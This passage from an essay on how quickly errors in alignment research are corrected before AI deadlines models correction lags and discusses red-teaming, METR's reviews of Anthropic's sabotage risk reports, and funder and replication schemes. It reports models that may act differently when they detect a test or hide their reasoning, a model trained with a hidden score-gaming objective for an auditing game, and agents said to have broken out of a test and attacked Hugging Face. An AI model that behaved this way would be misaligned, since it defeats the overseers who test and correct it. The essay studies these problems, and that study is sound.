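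A smoother version treats the deadline and the correction as two random events and calculates which comes first. Let M be the average time until the deadline and L the average lag. Assume that both follow exponential distributions, in which the chance of the event in the next month never changes. In any short period, the chance of the deadline is then proportional to 1/M and the chance of correction to 1/L. The probability that the deadline comes first is the deadline's share of the total:

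(1/M) / (1/M + 1/L) = L / (L + M).

The average lag in this model is about 1.44 times the median, because slow corrections raise the average. If the deadline is five years away on average, the chance that an error outlasts it is 22% for a median lag of one year, 51% for 3.68 years and 85% for twenty years. Uncertainty about the deadline hardly changes the risk for a slow field, where it is already high, but raises it from 3% to 22% for a field with a median lag of one year.

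The exponential distribution is a crude fit for real forecasts. It makes next month more likely than any later month, which exaggerates the risk for anyone who is confident of having a couple of years. Like the AI Futures Project's forecasts, it does have a long right tail, meaning some chance of a very late date. In a reply to a reader, the group explained that the uncertainty spreads over more years further out, partly because it expects growth in computing power and staff to slow.

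### Several errors, new errors and slow ones

A decision to release a system may depend on many findings. If each of N load-bearing errors has a chance r of outlasting the deadline, and their fates are independent, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − r)^N.

If there are ten errors, the median correction lag is one year and five years remain, r is 3%, but the chance that at least one error survives is 27%. With a four-year deadline, keeping that chance to 10% would require a median lag of about seven months. This is half the 1.2-year lag that would leave 10% of the errors uncorrected.

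Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If ten safety tests all assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not it detects a test, a single discovery could expose the error in all ten. Shared causes make it more likely that every error is gone by the deadline, but also more likely that a large group remains. The second outcome is the bigger concern for a company with several backup checks.

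Researchers also keep making new mistakes. If they publish k errors a year that other work depends on, and the median time to correct one is h years, the number of uncorrected errors settles at about k × h / ln 2. With four new errors a year and a median lag of one year, that is nearly six. Postponing the deadline by a decade would not reduce this number, because new errors would replace old ones as fast as researchers corrected them. Halving either the lag or the number of new errors a year would halve it.

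A delay helps much more if developers also stop relying on recent findings. If a company used only methods that had been open to criticism for at least two years, no more than a quarter of the original errors in those methods would remain at a lag of one year. However, the company's newest models might need newer methods. A two-year-old safety test, for example, may have been thoroughly checked but no longer work on them.

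The constant rate of correction is probably the most misleading assumption in the model. Given the 13-month median for honest errors in rheumatology, a constant rate would mean that the slowest quarter of retractions took at least 26 months, but Vettori and Iudici found that they took at least 47. Some errors are much harder to find or to get withdrawn than others, so the rate falls as the easy ones are retracted.

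Suppose four fifths of errors have a median correction lag of one year and the other fifth have a median of twenty years. Researchers will have corrected half of all the errors after about 1.4 years. If every error had that 1.4-year median, 8% would remain after five years. In the mixed set, 19% remain, and nearly nine out of ten of those are slow errors. After another five years, 14% still remain. Errors that no present test exposes would belong to the slow group, so a low median lag for the field's known mistakes is little evidence of how soon researchers will correct them.

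### More time or faster correction

People who want fewer errors at the deadline can postpone it or correct errors faster. In the simple formula, only the ratio of available time to median lag (T/h) matters, so lengthening the time by half has the same effect as cutting the lag by a third. But the value of a fixed delay depends heavily on how fast the field already corrects errors. Moving the deadline from four years away to six reduces the share of errors remaining from 87% to 81% if the median lag is twenty years, and from 16% to 6% if it is 1.5 years.

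Extending a delay from four years to six reduces the share of errors left uncorrected by the most percentage points when the median lag is about 3.4 years, from 44% to 30%. With a much shorter lag, few errors remain after four years, and with a much longer one, few are corrected in the extra two. If the lag is twenty years, developers would have to wait 66 years for the uncorrected share to fall to 10%. A delay is then useful mainly if people spend it making correction faster.

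These numbers bear on a proposal Amodei (2026) made in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. In 2023, he had thought slowing down made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists some of his proposed uses for the extra time, including better testing and research on what happens inside models.

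His argument implies that the lag has fallen since 2023, making extra time more valuable. If the deadline would otherwise be one year away, two extra years reduce the remaining errors from 50% to 13% with a lag of one year, from 83% to 57% with a lag of 3.68 years, and from 97% to 90% with a lag of twenty years. "Greatly reduce" fits the first case, but only loosely fits the second. The new-error problem also applies, because new models and new claims about them would still appear at a slower pace.

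Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) rules out stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. It proposes laws to pace development, including speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. Anthropic's own first step is much smaller, a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) calls this inadequate. Häggström imagines that AI might reach a dangerous level after six more generations of Claude models, in which case the waiting periods would total 84 days.

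An extra 84 days would remove about 15% of the errors that would otherwise remain if the median lag is one year, and about 4% if it is 3.68 years. These figures support Häggström, at least if the aim is to correct the research literature. A two-week wait could be more effective at catching simple faults in a newly trained model. If the median lag for such faults were 33 days, the time METR took to correct its estimates, a 14-day wait would catch about a quarter of them. Anthropic also describes the wait as an experiment, and the laws Amodei proposes could impose much longer waits.

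### Counting research effort instead of years

Calendar years may be the wrong unit for comparing how quickly fields correct errors. Biologists miscounted human chromosomes for more than thirty years, but few of them spent much of that time working on the count. If a correction takes a certain amount of work, a field that does more work each year should make it in fewer years.

To allow for this, T can instead be the total effort before the deadline, in years of work at today's pace. Suppose the effort in alignment research doubles every year for five years. The field then does 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 years of work at today's pace. With a median lag of 20 years of work, 34% of the errors would be left, compared with 84% if T is counted in calendar years. This is a serious objection to applying a lag from chromosome research directly to a growing field.

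But effort can also bring the deadline closer. METR's report suggests that Anthropic is reaching new capabilities about twice as fast as before. If alignment research also goes twice as fast, T and h both halve, and the share of errors left stays the same. If only capabilities speed up, a deadline four years away becomes two years away, and the share of errors left at a lag of 1.5 years rises from 16% to 40%. Which case is closer to the truth depends on whether AI helps people check research as much as it helps them build models. METR's estimate doesn't show which, because the index behind it, as Infobae notes, covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, and answers to the hardest questions in alignment are not easy to verify.

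Researchers who do more work also make more mistakes. If doubling the effort halves the lag but doubles the number of new errors, the number of uncorrected errors at any given time stays the same. More effort also may not shorten the part of the lag spent waiting. In the lie-detector example, the last eight of the 33 months passed after researchers had agreed. With ten times the effort, the first 25 months might have shrunk to two and a half, but the company's engineers could still have needed eight months to learn of the result and act on it. The whole lag would then fall to about ten and a half months, roughly a third of its original length.

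### Whether most errors matter

Most mistakes in a research literature don't affect any important decision. If alignment researchers have published 200 errors and one in twenty affects an important decision, only ten belong in these calculations. Leaving out the harmless errors lowers the count but doesn't change the share that remains uncorrected, unless important errors are corrected at a different speed.

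There is some reason to expect errors that important decisions depend on to be corrected faster than others. Medical guidelines reflected the evidence against vitamin E by 2007, though many specialists had been slow to accept it. People who write guidelines look for the best evidence because patients depend on the answer. A company that relies on a safety test has a similar reason to find out whether the test works, but it may also have a product that needs to pass it. Nobody has measured which motive is stronger, so the safest assumption may be that these errors last about as long as others.

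A good design can also limit the harm from any one mistake. Suppose a release goes badly wrong only if three safeguards all depend on uncorrected errors. At a median correction lag of 3.68 years, each error has a 39% chance of surviving for five years. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three survive is 6%, compared with 59% at a median lag of twenty years. This is the most hopeful of the calculations for a field that is slow to find its mistakes, but it relies on independence even more than the earlier one did. If all three safeguards rest on the same mistaken theory, they fail together, and the chance at the shorter lag goes back up to 39%.

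### If the timelines are long

The slower forecasts could be right. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the short timelines rely too heavily on benchmarks. A benchmark needs tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, so it leaves out much of the complexity of real work. Naam compares the forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the length of task AI could handle inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the popular extrapolations predict. This is the best evidence of slow progress, but it includes little or no data from Anthropic, the company that has reported the fastest progress. Naam says Anthropic has not released figures of the same quality.

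Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. An AI system appears to have done so in September 2026, although the proof still awaits formal validation.

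This record is a reason to move the slower forecasts earlier, but it doesn't show by how much. Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now. AI can therefore be ahead of forecasts on tests while its economic effects match them, as one would expect from Naam's argument. The panel and the survey also predate METR's report, so their participants might give earlier dates today.

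Short timelines matter even to a reader who thinks longer ones are more likely. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the deadline is one year away and a 75% chance that it is 23 years away. The expected share of errors left at the deadline is about 13% with a median correction lag of one year, 22% with a lag of 3.68 years and 58% with a lag of twenty years. For the two shorter lags, almost all of the expected remaining errors come from the one-year case, which is where correction within months would help most. A twenty-year lag would leave nearly half of the errors uncorrected even after 23 years.

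## Red-teaming, replication and paid error-finding

If the deadline is only a year or two away, researchers can't wait for someone to find their mistakes by chance. Nature Careers' *Cash for catching scientific errors* describes a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff that pushed European financial policy towards austerity. Three years later a doctoral student, Thomas Herndon, tried to reproduce its results for a class assignment. He found that a key calculation covered only 15 of the 20 countries it was meant to include. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted their errors but stood by their overall conclusion. Very little of those three years can have gone into checking the spreadsheet, because for most of that time nobody with a reason to check it had done so.

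Paying people to find faults shortens detection, because somebody starts looking at once, and demonstration, because they can afford to finish the work. It does less to shorten acceptance and uptake. Suppose that in the lie-detector example someone had paid for a check that exposed the flaw one month after publication, ten months sooner than the student did. If acceptance and uptake still took 22 months, the second company would have removed the detector in February 2029, eight months too late for a decision in June 2028. A paid check therefore also needs some way to make the authors respond and to get the result to the people who rely on the claim.

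### Attacking a model, a claim or an argument

People who red-team a model try to make it misbehave, for example by getting a chatbot to give dangerous instructions. One bad answer is enough to prove the fault. People can also red-team a research claim by checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion. A team doing this for the lie detector would try it on answers of equal length, and the fault they found would be in the researchers' test set rather than in the chatbot.

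A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can fail even if every experiment in it is sound. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives a small example. Anthropic had argued that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, were very unlikely to take harmful actions on their own initiative that would contribute to a later catastrophe. As one sign that Opus 4 could not carry out complex plans, Anthropic mentioned that people could easily trick it into ignoring its instructions. METR agreed that the model was easy to trick but thought this was barely any evidence about its reliability on complex tasks. A model that is easy to trick could still be good at long tasks.

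A company that only red-teams its model can miss faults of this kind. It might spend weeks provoking bad behavior without asking whether its tests would detect deception.

### A review step by step

The procedure below mostly follows METR's review of the Anthropic report, with a time limit added.

1. **Choose the load-bearing claims.** Near the start, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that it expected its own verdict to depend on, and asked the company to confirm them. It later complained that the report should say more clearly which evidence was critical, so that readers would know what would change the conclusion if it proved wrong. In published research, reviewers can look at who uses a paper. Jané and Mvududu (2026), in *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials*, describe a project that audits medical trials. Its first two audits found 139 violations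 of research integrity, and 26 clinical guidelines and 94 systematic reviews had cited the flawed trials. A citation doesn't prove that a guideline depended on the trial, but it is a good place to start looking.

2. **Give the reviewers access.** METR received the full report without redactions, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from its tests of the models, and some of the internal evidence behind an earlier safety decision. It also questioned key employees. One of its questions was whether any employee had raised concerns as a whistleblower about the report or the work behind it.

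3. **Set a time limit.** A limit gets the review finished before the decision it is meant to inform. It also tells readers how much searching went into a clean result. But too short a limit favors shallow faults. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, say that in their experience it takes much longer than several weeks to find a deep flaw in a machine-learning paper and prove that it matters.

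4. **Score each fault by its effect on the conclusion.** METR called an issue "minor" if it was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, "significant" if it made some claim meaningfully less certain but left the conclusion standing, and "critical" if it would probably affect the conclusion. This stops a long list of trivial complaints from looking worse than one fatal error.

5. **Make the authors answer.** They should correct each fault, or explain in writing why they disagree, by a fixed date. The reviewers then say which answers they accept. Anthropic revised its report several times in response to METR, and METR published the disagreements that remained. A stricter rule would bar anyone from relying on a disputed claim until the authors had answered.

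The last step matters most for the correction lag. In the lie-detector example, fourteen months passed between demonstration and acceptance, partly because the original group could dismiss the student's test and wait for someone else to repeat it. A deadline for the reply and a reviewer who already had access to the larger models might have settled that objection in weeks.

### Planting a fault to see who finds it

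Reviewers of a real system don't know how many faults they have missed. One way to test them is to plant a fault and see whether they find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model with the hidden aim of getting high scores from the automated scoring programs used in training, even when this made its answers worse for users. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because it had learned that the programs gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

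Four teams had three days to find the model's aim, which they hadn't been told. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. The successful teams' methods included the sparse autoencoders discussed earlier and searches of the training data.

Teams with full access found the one planted fault in three days or less. This supports giving reviewers more than a chat window, but four teams is a very small sample. A method that works only half the time has a one-in-eight chance of succeeding in three out of three attempts. The teams also knew there was something to find. A reviewer of an ordinary model might give up sooner or accept an innocent explanation for an odd answer.

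A later benchmark, AuditBench (2026), addresses the shortage of examples with 56 models and 14 kinds of planted behavior. This lets researchers estimate how often a method misses a planted behavior, which they can't do from a single game. Most of the benchmark's tests use an AI system as the investigator, and some tools that looked useful on their own did little to help it find the behavior.

Planted faults may differ from natural ones, though. Designers can only plant faults they have thought of, so a game can't show whether auditors would find a problem nobody has imagined.

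### What METR's reviews changed

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations the company might later have under its own safety policy. They published it on October 28, 2025, with METR's review and an internal one. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 and 3. The difference doesn't give the exact number of fixes, because some of the issues in the published version were new and Anthropic also fixed others that METR had raised in conversation. At METR's suggestion, the company added some information about how Opus 4 and 4.1 differed.

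The main conclusion, that the risk was low, did not change. METR agreed with it and found no critical issues. Its main disagreement was over Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might act on simple bad motives without writing them down, and that Anthropic's tests could then miss them. METR considered this unlikely and said the possibility only slightly reduced its confidence.

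This improved the argument, but the models were already in public use, so the review came too late to inform their release. The review of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, also came too late to inform its release. METR (2026) reviewed a version of Anthropic's risk report dated February 11 and a revised version dated March 3, and published both reviews on March 12. The exchange took 29 days from the date of the first version, about as long as METR took to correct its own time-horizon estimates. That is fast enough to meet most of the deadlines considered in the previous section.

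METR again agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, so some of the evidence for the safety case came from the deployment. Relying on such evidence may be acceptable when a developer can withdraw the model, as Anthropic could here, but it would not work for a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

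Other reviews take longer to appear. METR (2026) also reviewed the section on automated research in a separate Anthropic report dated February 2026, and published its review on May 8, more than nine weeks after the end of February.

### Bounties for mistakes in psychology

Software companies pay hackers who report security holes. ERROR, a project at the University of Bern, has applied the idea to published research since February 2024, mostly in psychology. According to Nature Careers, ERROR pays a reviewer up to 1,000 Swiss francs to check a highly cited paper for mistakes in its code, statistics and references. Reviewers get a bonus for any errors they find, and bigger errors earn more, up to 2,500 francs. The authors get 250 francs for answering questions and sharing their data, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

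The project had 250,000 francs (about $289,000) to check 100 papers in four years, or 2,500 francs a paper. This is cheap compared with the cost of research that builds on a mistake, but nobody has shown how much the checking saves. *ERЯOR*, a later description of the Bern project, lists estimating the ratio of benefits to costs as one of the project's two major goals.

ERROR published its first review in May 2024, three months after launching. Russell Poldrack of Stanford University checked a 2018 paper by Jan Wessel of the University of Iowa and found only minor errors. Wessel then ran a simulation, reported by Nature Careers, and estimated a 96% chance that his data still contained at least one undetected error. Most small errors don't change a result, so his estimate doesn't imply that his conclusion was probably wrong.

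Getting permission has been harder than finding errors. By August 2024 the team had selected 134 papers, but authors had agreed to a review of only 17. Many authors never replied, and others no longer had the data or said they couldn't legally share it. Authors who expect their papers to pass are probably more willing to take part, so the error rate in those 17 papers may be lower than in psychology generally.

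Reviewers can be reluctant too. The people with the right skills are often doctoral students or recent graduates, who may damage their careers by criticizing someone senior. A fee of 1,000 francs hardly compensates for that risk. An AI company or a funder could avoid both problems by making the check a condition of using or paying for the work, as discussed in the next section.

### Repeating whole studies

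ERROR's reviewers can catch a faulty calculation, but catching a result that was due to chance requires collecting new evidence. One of the largest recent attempts to do so is SCORE, a program funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). They drew claims from 3,900 social and behavioral science papers published between 2009 and 2018, and tested some of those claims in three ways.

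| What the checkers did | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the same analysis on the same data | 143 | 74% gave at least roughly the same result, 54% exactly the same |
| Tried other reasonable analyses of the same data | 100 | 74% of the new analyses led to the original conclusion |
| Tested the claim on new data | 164 | 49% replicated |

In the first test, 77% of the papers gave exactly the same result when their authors had shared both data and code, compared with 11% when the checkers had to rebuild the data from public sources. Some of the failures with rebuilt data may come from the rebuilding rather than from errors in the papers.

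For the third test, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) counted a claim as replicated if the new result was statistically significant and had the same pattern as the original. The replication studies were large enough to have a median 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. The typical effect they found was less than half as strong as in the original papers. The 49% figure depends on the definition of success, and across thirteen definitions, the share of papers that replicated ranged from 29% to 75%.

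Tyner and colleagues stress that a failed replication doesn't prove the original claim was false. The effect might exist only in some settings, or the new study might have its own mistakes. A claim can also be false despite a successful replication, because both studies can share the same design flaw. If the student in the lie-detector example had repeated the experiment with the original test set, she would have reproduced the misleading 95% accuracy.

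The work was slow and expensive. SCORE began in 2019 and reported its main results in April 2026, thirteen months after the journal received the replication paper. By then, the original papers were between seven and seventeen years old. The Center for Open Science, which coordinated the replications, expected up to about $7.6 million for its part (*Can machines determine the credibility of research claims?*, 2019). HigherGov, a database of government awards, lists $6.76 million in commitments. Dividing that by the 164 replicated papers gives about $41,000 each, roughly fourteen times what ERROR budgeted per paper. This is a rough estimate because the commitments also covered other parts of the program and exclude what other teams received.

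Alignment researchers can replicate work faster, since they can often rerun an experiment in days. They are probably short of skilled attention, so it makes sense to repeat only the studies that a decision depends on. SCORE started from a random sample of papers and aimed to find better ways of judging how credible research claims are. But a company deciding whether to release a model would learn more from repeating the three studies behind its safety case than from repeating thirty chosen at random.

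### A place to publish refutations

A finished refutation still has to reach readers. Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which Schaeffer and colleagues say have no reliable way to correct the record. Conferences don't have permanent editors who can withdraw a paper, and nobody can force the authors to withdraw it. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, a roughly tenfold increase in less than a decade. Since reviewers can't catch every error before publication, Schaeffer and colleagues propose that NeurIPS and similar conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track for papers that correct earlier ones.

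One of their examples comes from alignment research. In 2020 OpenAI researchers studied a way to improve a model by having it write n answers and keeping the one that a scoring program likes best. They gave a formula for how far this moves the model from its original behavior:

log n − (n − 1)/n.

Later researchers used the formula to study what happens when a model is optimized too hard for a high score. But the formula gives only an upper limit, and the true distance can be much smaller. For example, if a model always gives the same answer, choosing the best of four changes nothing, so the distance is zero, but the formula gives 0.64. Other researchers pointed out the error in 2024, more than three years after publication, a longer delay than in any of the ten alignment cases described earlier. As far as Schaeffer and colleagues know, nobody has checked whether correcting the error changes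 the later studies' results. The formula may be close enough for models that can give a great many different answers, so the damage could be small.

Under the proposal, reviewers would judge a refutation by whether it is correct, addresses a central claim and helps future research, and by how influential the criticized paper was. They would reject complaints about minor details. The criticized authors could respond, and the conference would link the refutation to the original paper. That link might be the most useful part, because it would keep the correction publicly visible instead of leaving it to spread by word of mouth. This was the difference that mattered in the model by LaCroix and colleagues.

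Critiques are easy to miss when nothing links them to the original paper. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a well-known 2019 paper on why small changes to an image can fool a computer. A critique in the online journal Distill has 2% as many citations as that paper. In another case, a researcher found that a new training method had beaten its rival only because the rival was badly tuned. He posted this on Twitter but never wrote a paper because he thought the field wouldn't value one.

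Some people think a separate track is unnecessary because conferences already accept important refutations and have given awards to some. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that reviewers are often indifferent to the earlier work or occasionally have ties to its authors, though they admit their evidence is mostly anecdotal. Another concern is that refutations can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues cite one whose authors claimed that a defense against manipulated images didn't work, then found errors in their experiments and revised the claim.

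None of the largest machine-learning conferences had such a track when Schaeffer and colleagues proposed one in 2025. They suggested starting with a pilot, and cited the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track as a precedent. NeurIPS had created that track because researchers had too little incentive to work on datasets and benchmarks. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* invites studies that try to reproduce earlier results, but its scope is narrower than that of the track they proposed.

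The track would mainly help by making false claims less likely to be accepted. A prestigious place to publish negative results should get more of them into print, and in the model by Nissen and colleagues, publishing more negative results has that effect. The track would not be fast, because a critic who missed one year's deadline might have to wait for another conference. Urgent corrections would still have to go out first as preprints or blog posts.

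### When reviewers find nothing

A clean review is reassuring only if the reviewers would probably have found a fault. Let p be the chance, before the review, that a claim has a serious fault, and s the chance that the review finds such a fault if it exists. If the review raises no false alarms, the chance that a fault remains after a clean result is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + 1 − p].

Suppose p, the chance of a serious fault before the review, is 20%. A clean result lowers that chance to 6% if the review catches three quarters of serious faults, but only to 16% if it catches one quarter. In both cases the company can truthfully announce that independent experts found no serious problem.

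METR's main disagreement with Anthropic over Opus 4.6 was about s. METR doubted that the company's tests for bad behavior were sensitive enough, partly because the model might recognize a test and behave better. METR also knew of some minor misbehavior the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the revised report, still found places where more analysis could improve it. Games with planted faults are the most direct way to measure s, although the result applies only to faults like the planted ones.

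Adding reviewers helps less if they all think alike. Suppose each reviewer misses 40% of faults. If their misses are independent, a team of ten will miss only about one fault in 10,000. But if 30% of faults depend on an assumption that every reviewer shares, the team will miss at least 30%. Researchers who review alignment work often come from the same small community as its authors, a complaint Summerfield and colleagues made about research on scheming. A sensible precaution is to include someone who doubts the whole approach, and to pay for the extra time an outsider needs to learn the material.

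METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist, so readers can't tell how much those answers mattered. Anthropic marked every redaction in its public report, and METR judged that the redactions were reasonable and protected commercial information or prevented misuse. This helps, but outside critics still can't discover whether METR misread a confidential document. Giving a second group the same access would help, especially if it wrote its verdict before seeing METR's.

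## Reviews imposed by funders, laboratories and regulators

An independent review shortens the correction lag only if someone acts on it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* reports that months earlier, two employees had told executives they were worried about how the company monitored its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees, who had no power to stop the tests, say the company added no safeguards. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously.

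Funders, and people who decide whether a system may go ahead, can act before researchers agree. In the lie-detector example, the original group's funder could have held back its next payment until the group repeated the test with answers of equal length. A regulator could have barred the two companies from counting the detector as evidence. Neither would have needed to persuade the detector's defenders. But the funder has no say over a company's release checks, and a regulator who is wrong can impose the mistake on everyone.

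### What a funder can do

A funder can pay for a project in stages, with a stopping rule, a condition agreed in advance under which the money ends. The British agency ARIA used stages in its Safeguarded AI program. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the second phase of one part of the program was to run from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027, with the winning team reporting against agreed technical milestones throughout. ARIA cancelled this phase in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, who runs the program, had concluded that ordinary commercial progress would soon supply many of the AI capabilities the team was meant to develop.

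The break between phases made stopping easy, but no stopping rule prompted the decision. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says it hadn't occurred to him that he could abandon the selection so late. He had told colleagues that he would more likely than not choose no team, and the agency's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop. With a written rule, the agency would have considered stopping without relying on a lucky conversation.

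A funder can also pay a second team to verify the work of the first. *A controlled trial for reproducibility* (2020), by Marc Raphael, Paul Sheehan and Gary Vora, describes how DARPA's biology office had a separate laboratory try to reproduce a research team's results while that team was still working. The paper puts the cost at 3% to 8% of a program's annual spending. The original researchers could still answer questions and DARPA could still change the project, whereas the SCORE replications came years too late for that.

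Proposals to replicate earlier work rarely win grants when they compete with proposals for new research, so some funders reserve money for them. In 2016 the Dutch Research Council set aside €3 million over three years for repeating earlier studies.

Finally, a funder can offer prizes for criticism of its own views. GiveWell, which recommends charities, ran a contest in 2022 for critiques of its cost-effectiveness estimates. It gave two first prizes of $20,000, one for a critique of its analysis of water treatment and the other for a critique of how it handles uncertainty. Earlier that year, an outside group had pointed out that GiveWell's model of deworming programs ignored the possibility that the benefits fade over time. GiveWell agreed and estimated that it would have given these programs several million dollars less if its model had included this decline. The correction was especially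 useful because GiveWell also controlled the money that depended on the mistaken estimate.

Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work, held a similar contest in 2023. It paid $225,000 for six essays on when advanced AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. One winner argued that financial markets were not behaving as if transformative AI was near, and another that human evolution gives no reason to expect AI to suddenly escape its training. The judges said they didn't endorse every conclusion. Such a prize can attract well-argued criticism, but it doesn't oblige the funder to change anything. The funder would make a stronger commitment by also saying beforehand which grants it would reconsider if a critic won.

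### What funders of alignment research ask for

The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is one of the field's larger public funds. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, or roughly £450,000 each, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Under the terms in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, an expert "research sponsor" helps shortlisted applicants improve their proposals over four weeks, and then a panel that excludes the sponsors assesses the proposals. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after the researchers report on agreed milestones, and may also hold check-in meetings. At the end, staff review a final report to check whether the project met all its agreed outcomes. UK AISI uses the same payment rule in its more recent grants.

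Paying in arrears gives the fund leverage over teams every month, but the guidance is about delivery, so a team could meet every milestone and still publish something false. The selection criteria also favor originality and work beyond "incremental improvements". A proposal to check someone else's result would probably score badly on originality, though it could score well on relevance and feasibility. The fund could change this by reserving a small share of its money for checks on its own projects. At DARPA's rate of 3% to 8%, that would be about £0.8 million to £2.2 million of the first round.

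In 2025, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November, offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research and asked applicants to begin with a 300-word statement. A short statement makes it easier for newcomers to apply, which matters in a field that outsiders find hard to enter. But the funder reviews it before there are any results to check, so this review can't catch mistakes the researchers make later.

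### A three-year grant with a review at twelve months

Suppose a grant runs from January 2027 to December 2029, and the funder reviews the published results after twelve months and again at the end. After each review the researchers have two months to answer, and the funder takes another month to act. Assume for now that the reviews catch every error.

The longest an error can last is the longest gap between reviews plus the time the funder needs to act. An error published on the first day lasts 15 months, because the first review comes after 12 months and the funder takes another 3 to act. An error published just after the first review waits 24 months for the final review and lasts 27 months in all, until the end of March 2030.

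| Reviews after | Longest time an error lasts | Average, if errors appear evenly over the grant |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 36 months | 27 months | 13 months |
| 18 and 36 months | 21 months | 12 months |
| 12, 24 and 36 months | 15 months | 9 months |

If the funder can afford only one review before the end, moving it from twelve months to eighteen cuts the longest wait for a review by six months. But with the earlier review, the funder finds out about a bad start before it has spent half the money.

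Real reviews miss some errors. If each review catches only half of the errors present, 42% of errors will outlast the grant with reviews at 12 and 36 months, and 29% with annual reviews. The reviews put no upper limit on how long those errors go uncorrected. If the funder skips the final review, there is also no limit for errors published after the 12-month review.

Even the annual schedule is slow when the deadline is one or two years away. If someone publishes serious evidence against a result, a funder that pays monthly could withhold the next payment until the researchers reply or agree to a new test. But all of these measures affect only the grant. A company that has already built the result into its safety checks may never hear that the funder withdrew its support.

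### Slow research and wrong research

Frequent reviews could do more harm than good. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding biomedical research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) supports scientists for five years at a time, lets them change direction, and tolerates early failure. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly pays for defined projects lasting three to five years, and the money stops at once if the agency doesn't renew the grant.

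According to MIT News, an early version of the study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and tracked their work through 2006. It compared them with 393 NIH-funded winners of early-career prizes and 92 holders of a prestigious NIH award. In the published paper, the HHMI scientists produced 39% more papers than similar NIH-funded scientists, and 96% more papers that ended up among the most-cited 1%. They also produced about 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. One would expect this if HHMI's terms encouraged them to take risks.

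HHMI didn't choose scientists at random, and its judges may have seen promise that a publication record doesn't show. More importantly here, the study counted citations rather than errors, and a false claim can collect many citations, as the critical positivity ratio did. HHMI also reviews its scientists after five years, so the comparison is evidence against short review cycles that punish failure, but it gives little evidence about checking results for mistakes.

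Serious errors and a lack of results are easy to confuse because a single progress review usually covers both. Suppose a funder reviews 100 grants after a year. Twenty teams have published a serious error, 30 are doing sound work but have no results yet, and 50 are sound and on schedule. If the funder ends the projects that have no results, it loses 30 sound ones and may keep all 20 with errors. The lie-detector team would easily pass this kind of review because of its 95% accuracy.

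If the funder instead looks for mistakes in what the teams have published, it leaves the slow teams alone. A review that catches 60% of the serious errors and wrongly faults 5% of the sound teams would identify 12 of the 20 teams with errors and accuse four of the other 80. The funder can limit the harm to those four by paying for a new test when it suspects an error, and ending the grant only if the team refuses. So it seems possible to catch errors without ending slow research, at least when there is a result to test. Theoretical work may have nothing to check after a year, and reviewers should then say that they learned very little. Researchers may also start choosing safe claims that reviewers can't fault, and the field would then lose some of the risky work that HHMI's terms seem to encourage.

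### When the funder is wrong

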